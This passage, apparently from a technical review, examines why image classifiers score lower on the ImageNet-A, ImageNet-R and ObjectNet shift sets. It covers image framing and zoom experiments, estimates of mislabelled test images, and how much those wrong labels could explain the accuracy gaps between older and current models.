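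The choice of image size can therefore move the ImageNet-A gap by tens of points, and a comparison between models should report it. *LR0.FM* (2025) tested 66 versions of ten image-and-text models on 15 datasets and found that higher-resolution models were less robust to low-resolution pictures, so a model designed for large images isn't automatically the safer choice.

### Finding the object or recognising it

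Among the experiments on recent models, the one that most clearly separates the effects of background and size used other datasets. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, studied three multimodal models that answered questions about small details in photographs. They took the questions that a model got wrong at first but right after zooming in on the relevant region, then tested which simpler changes would have been enough. On two of the benchmarks, when the first image had been reduced to half its original pixels or fewer, masking the background corrected 23% to 38% of these errors. Enlarging the region, using only pixels the model had already received, corrected 65% to 74%. Enlarging a random region in the same way corrected 1% or 2%.

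This reverses Li and colleagues' conclusion that background matters more than size. The difference in tasks could explain the reversal, because a question about the colour of a particular bag tells the model which object to look for, whereas a classifier gets no such cue. A tester could use Li and colleagues' boxes to make the same comparison on ImageNet-A. This would mean masking the background without enlarging the object, then enlarging the object without removing the background, and checking which change corrects more of a recent model's errors.

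Li and colleagues also looked at which parts of 100 ImageNet-A photographs most influenced a ResNeXt-50's predictions. In about 70% of its errors, those parts didn't overlap with the labelled object. For example, it labelled a stingray "volcano", largely because of the background. But when the researchers looked for the parts that supported the correct label, they often found the object, as they did for the stingray. In such cases the network had probably detected some evidence of the object but given more weight to the background.

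Better framing can't explain most of the difference between old and new models. CLIP scores 71.3% on ImageNet-A with one ordinary centre crop, more than the ResNet-50 reaches with the best of 324 zooms. ViT-B/32 passes CLIP's score only when the label is used to choose among all 324 zooms. CLIP must therefore recognise many objects that the ResNet-50 misses at every zoom.

Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate photographs and describe several kinds of error. Networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and a crop could remove those cues. They also mistook digital clocks for keyboards and calculators, which a crop would not obviously fix. Other errors fit neither pattern well. For different frames of the same American alligator swimming, networks predicted unrelated classes, including "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

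## Wrong and missing labels in the test sets

A classifier's correct answer counts as an error if the label is wrong. Volkov and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph labelled "pier" that contains a suspension bridge and a cliff but no pier, so a classifier that answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong. Even when the label is correct, a classifier can be marked wrong for naming another object in the photograph, such as the wall clock in their "barbershop" example.

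### Why bad labels matter more for better classifiers

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photographs in a test set have wrong labels, and classifiers never give those wrong labels. A classifier that recognises 40% of the objects gives 400 correct answers, but about 20 of them count as errors because the labels are wrong. Those are 3% of its 620 recorded errors. A classifier that recognises 96% gives 960 correct answers, of which about 48 count as errors. It makes only 40 real mistakes, so more than half of its 88 recorded errors come from the labels.

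Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found a similar proportion for a large vision transformer with 89.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. On a 20,000-photograph subset for which earlier researchers had listed several acceptable labels, the model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed all 676 and decided that about 44% weren't clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or the label was faulty or unclear. In one case, the model had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design.

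The panel still judged about 40% of the remaining mistakes obviously wrong. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set modeled on ImageNet's, 47 of 100 sampled answers that had been marked wrong were actually correct or had problematic labels.

### Top-5 accuracy, multiple labels and relabelling

Top-5 accuracy is the easiest remedy because it needs only the logits and the existing labels, so a tester can use it on all three shift sets. Borji points out two weaknesses. A classifier's five guesses may all name objects in the picture and still miss the label. A classifier can also get a turtle image right by listing all five of ImageNet's turtle classes, without being able to tell them apart. If the label is wrong, the classifier is scored correct only when its guesses include the wrong class.

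A second remedy is to list every valid label for each photograph and accept any of them. This deals with the clock in the barbershop, but it is more lenient than ordinary scoring when a picture contains many objects. Relabelling also removes wrong labels.

Correcting a test set's labels can raise measured accuracy much more when the old labels are still accepted than when they are replaced. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) applied the new ImageNet labels of Volkov and colleagues to ImageNet-Hard, about half of whose images are ImageNet photographs. For 32% of those photographs with a settled label, every answer the benchmark accepted was wrong. Adding the corrected classes while keeping the old answers raised the best classifier's accuracy by 8.0 points. Accepting only the corrected classes raised it by 1.0 point, because the classifier also lost credit for naming classes that weren't in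 the picture.

Neither remedy is available yet for the three shift sets. Borji noted in 2021 that ObjectNet had no lists of all the valid labels for its images. ImageNet itself has been independently relabelled several times, but Guo reports no independent relabelling of ImageNet-A or of the ObjectNet and ImageNet-R images in ImageNet-Hard.

Correcting only the ImageNet labels will usually widen the gap. Taesiri and colleagues scored networks on ImageNet with both the original labels and ReaL, a 2020 relabelling that accepts any valid label. Using ReaL to score the same answers raised the ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 82.6% on ImageNet, which widened its ObjectNet gap from 39.6 to 46.5 points. Rescoring the large CLIP model's answers in the same way widened its gap from 8.7 to 14.4 points.

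### The 2026 reannotation of ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators, none of them experts in fine-grained subjects such as wildlife, worked through related classes in groups. Before labelling the photographs in each class, they studied them and wrote a working definition. They could also see suggestions from models, which helped them notice objects but may have influenced their decisions.

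| What the annotators found | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid label, original wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid labels, original wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The second, fourth and fifth rows add up to 6,036 photographs, or about 12%, which is the published share with wrong labels. The third and fourth rows add up to the 33.3% with several valid labels.

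Such totals depend on how thoroughly people check the photographs. Earlier relabelling projects found several valid labels for only 11% to 22% of the photographs they covered. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) initially estimated that 6% of ImageNet labels were wrong, using an algorithm to flag suspicious photographs for people to check. Experts then examined some photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and judged about 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. Guo found that the new labels and ReaL agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs.

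The new labels contain mistakes too. In an earlier round covering 625 classes, Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck photographs where they had replaced the original label and GPT-4o disagreed with the replacement. Of the rechecked photographs that had been given a single new label, 50.6% had one that was completely wrong. Volkov and colleagues have since added a second round of checking, which was unfinished when they published.

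Correcting the labels raises some models' accuracy much more than others'. On the photographs that contain an ImageNet object, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 91.3%. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's training labels and often repeats the original label even where the annotators rejected it. It matched the original label on about 43,940 photographs. The annotators accepted that label on at most 42,570 of these, so EVA-02 gave an answer they considered wrong on at least 1,370.

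Those answers make up nearly three points of EVA-02's ImageNet accuracy. The annotators may be mistaken and EVA-02 right in some cases, but in others the model has probably learned ImageNet's labelling patterns, which would not raise its accuracy on a shift set with correct labels. Part of a gap can therefore come from errors that ImageNet's training and test labels share.

### Estimating bad labels in the shift sets

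Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in the shift sets without relabelling them:

1. They ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, the largest SigLIP 2 model they tested, on ImageNet and kept the photographs on which both gave the same answer. They left out photographs with no valid label and classes that the shift set doesn't contain.
2. They measured how often the shared answer was wrong according to the new ImageNet labels.
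3. They kept the shift-set images on which the two models agreed, and measured how often the shared answer differed from the existing label.
4. They subtracted the first error rate from the second and multiplied the difference by the number of shift-set images they had kept.

On ImageNet-A the models agreed on 3,541 photographs, and their shared answer contradicted the label on 14.80% of them, or 524. At the ImageNet rate of 2.57%, the models' own mistakes would account for 91. The remaining 433 are the estimated bad labels:

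(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 = 433.

| Shift set | Images | Images where both models agree | Error rate on ImageNet | Error rate on shift set | Estimated bad labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ObjectNet, 113 classes | 18,574 | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |

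Volkov and colleagues present these figures as lower bounds. The method can't detect bad labels on images where the two models disagree, and they disagree on more than half of ImageNet-A.

### Are the estimates really lower bounds?

The subtraction assumes that when two models agree, they are wrong as often on ImageNet as on the shift set. If the shift set is harder, some of the extra disagreements with its labels are the models' mistakes, and the supposed lower bound is too high.

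ImageNet-A seems harder than ImageNet for GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. GPT-5.4 is right on 77.9% of ImageNet's single-label photographs and SigLIP2-g on 89.7%, so both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 67%. They agree on only 47% of ImageNet-A photographs. Volkov and colleagues chose these models because they consider the models' errors uncorrelated, citing Kisel and colleagues. But Kisel and colleagues found only that language models' error patterns resembled those of other vision models less closely, and they tested GPT-4o, not GPT-5.4.

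If the two models were jointly wrong on 10% of the ImageNet-A photographs where they agree, instead of 2.57%, the estimate would fall from 433 bad labels to 170. It would reach zero only if their joint error rate were 5.8 times as high as on ImageNet. The estimates for ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are more sensitive to this rate and would reach zero if it were 1.7 times as high as on ImageNet. The paintings in ImageNet-R and the chairs lying on their backs in ObjectNet could easily cause an increase of that size.

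The two error rates also use different label rules. On ImageNet, the shared answer counts as correct if it matches any valid label, but each shift-set image has only one label. If both models answer "dining table" for an ObjectNet photograph of a chair beside a table, the method counts the correct label "chair" as bad. This probably matters most for ObjectNet, whose scenes are cluttered, and least for ImageNet-A, where graduate students looked for photographs of a single object.

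The method does better on ImageNetV2, where it estimates 436 bad labels among 10,000 photographs, or 4.4%. An independent human relabelling of ImageNetV2 that Guo used found 11.9%, so the estimate is a safe lower bound there. But ImageNetV2 imitates ImageNet's collection process, so the two models should behave similarly on both, which is less likely for the three shift sets.

### What human audits found

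Keeping only the photographs that a classifier gets wrong also tends to collect mislabelled ones, because when the label is wrong, a correct prediction is scored as an error. Guo tested this by applying part of the ImageNet-A filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Before filtering, 6.5% of the labels were wrong. The filter kept 2.3% of the photographs, and 24.1% of those had wrong labels. Mislabelled photographs were more than four times as likely as correctly labelled ones to pass the filter.

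The graduate students who picked the final ImageNet-A photographs seem to have removed many of the bad labels. Guo had one volunteer judge the labels of 200 random ImageNet-A photographs without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer couldn't decide on 60 and judged 14 of the other 140 wrong (10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%). Volkov and colleagues' 5.8% and the 6.5% for ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes are both near the bottom of this range. ImageNet-A's labels may therefore be wrong no more often than ImageNet's.

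One volunteer's judgments are a weak basis for a precise figure. In a test on photographs with known answers, the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected a correct one, and adjusting for this raises the estimate to 14%. But two recent AI models both rejected only 4.0% of the labels in a larger sample of 600, and they agreed with the volunteer on just one of the 14. The share of wrong labels would be 7% if every undecided photograph counted as correct and 37% if every one counted as wrong.

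The same volunteer judged the labels of 21 of 32 ObjectNet photographs (66%) wrong. The photographs came from ImageNet-Hard, which contains only images that CLIP misclassified at every zoom, so the figure doesn't describe ObjectNet as a whole. ObjectNet's workers photographed objects they had been asked to find, so the volunteer may have judged some labels wrong only because the object was unrecognisable. ImageNet-R appears to have no published human audit of its labels.

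### How much of the gap bad labels could explain

The next table assumes that Volkov and colleagues' estimates are correct and that every bad label causes one of the classifier's correct answers to be marked wrong. The old models are a ResNeXt-50 for ImageNet-A and a ResNet-50 for the other two sets. The last two columns use the error rates of the largest model in *Perception Encoder*. These rates are upper limits on the model's matched-class gaps.

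| Shift set | Bad labels | Old model's gap | Largest share explained | Current model's errors | Largest share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 5.8% | 87.9 points | 7% | 7.4% | 78% |
| ImageNet-R | 1.5% | 56.0 points | 3% | 3.5% | 43% |
| ObjectNet | 2.3% | 39.6 points | 6% | 11.8% | 20% |

Bad labels are a minor cause of the gap for old networks. Even if 16% of the labels were bad, the top of the volunteer's confidence interval, they would explain only 18% of the ResNeXt-50's gap on ImageNet-A. The true share is much smaller, because correcting a label helps only if the network recognises the object. A newly trained ResNet-50 gets 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. At that rate, correcting the labels would let it get about nine more of the 433 photographs right, raising its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

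A current model might recognise most of those objects, so the labels could account for most of its remaining errors on ImageNet-A. If 5.8% of the labels are wrong and a model never repeats a wrong label, it can score at most 94.2%. BASIC-L reached 94.17% in 2022. If the volunteer's 10% is right, the limit would be 90%, and both BASIC-L and the largest *Perception Encoder* model have passed it. Either fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong, or these models repeat some of the mistakes. They could plausibly do so, because ImageNet-A's labels began as tags supplied by website users, and both models learned from text that accompanied images online.

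Wrong labels also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so only the difference in label error rates between the two sets contributes to a matched-class gap. With 10% wrong labels on ImageNet-A and 6.5% on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, a classifier that recognised every object would have a gap of 3.5 points. The volunteer's confidence interval is wide enough that the true gap could be zero.

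Label errors can also change how different kinds of model compare. On ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that correcting labels raised the average effective robustness of 22 CLIP-style models from −3.7 to +2.1 points, which would change the conclusion from less robust than expected to more robust than expected. However, AI models made many of those corrections. On the half with human corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.
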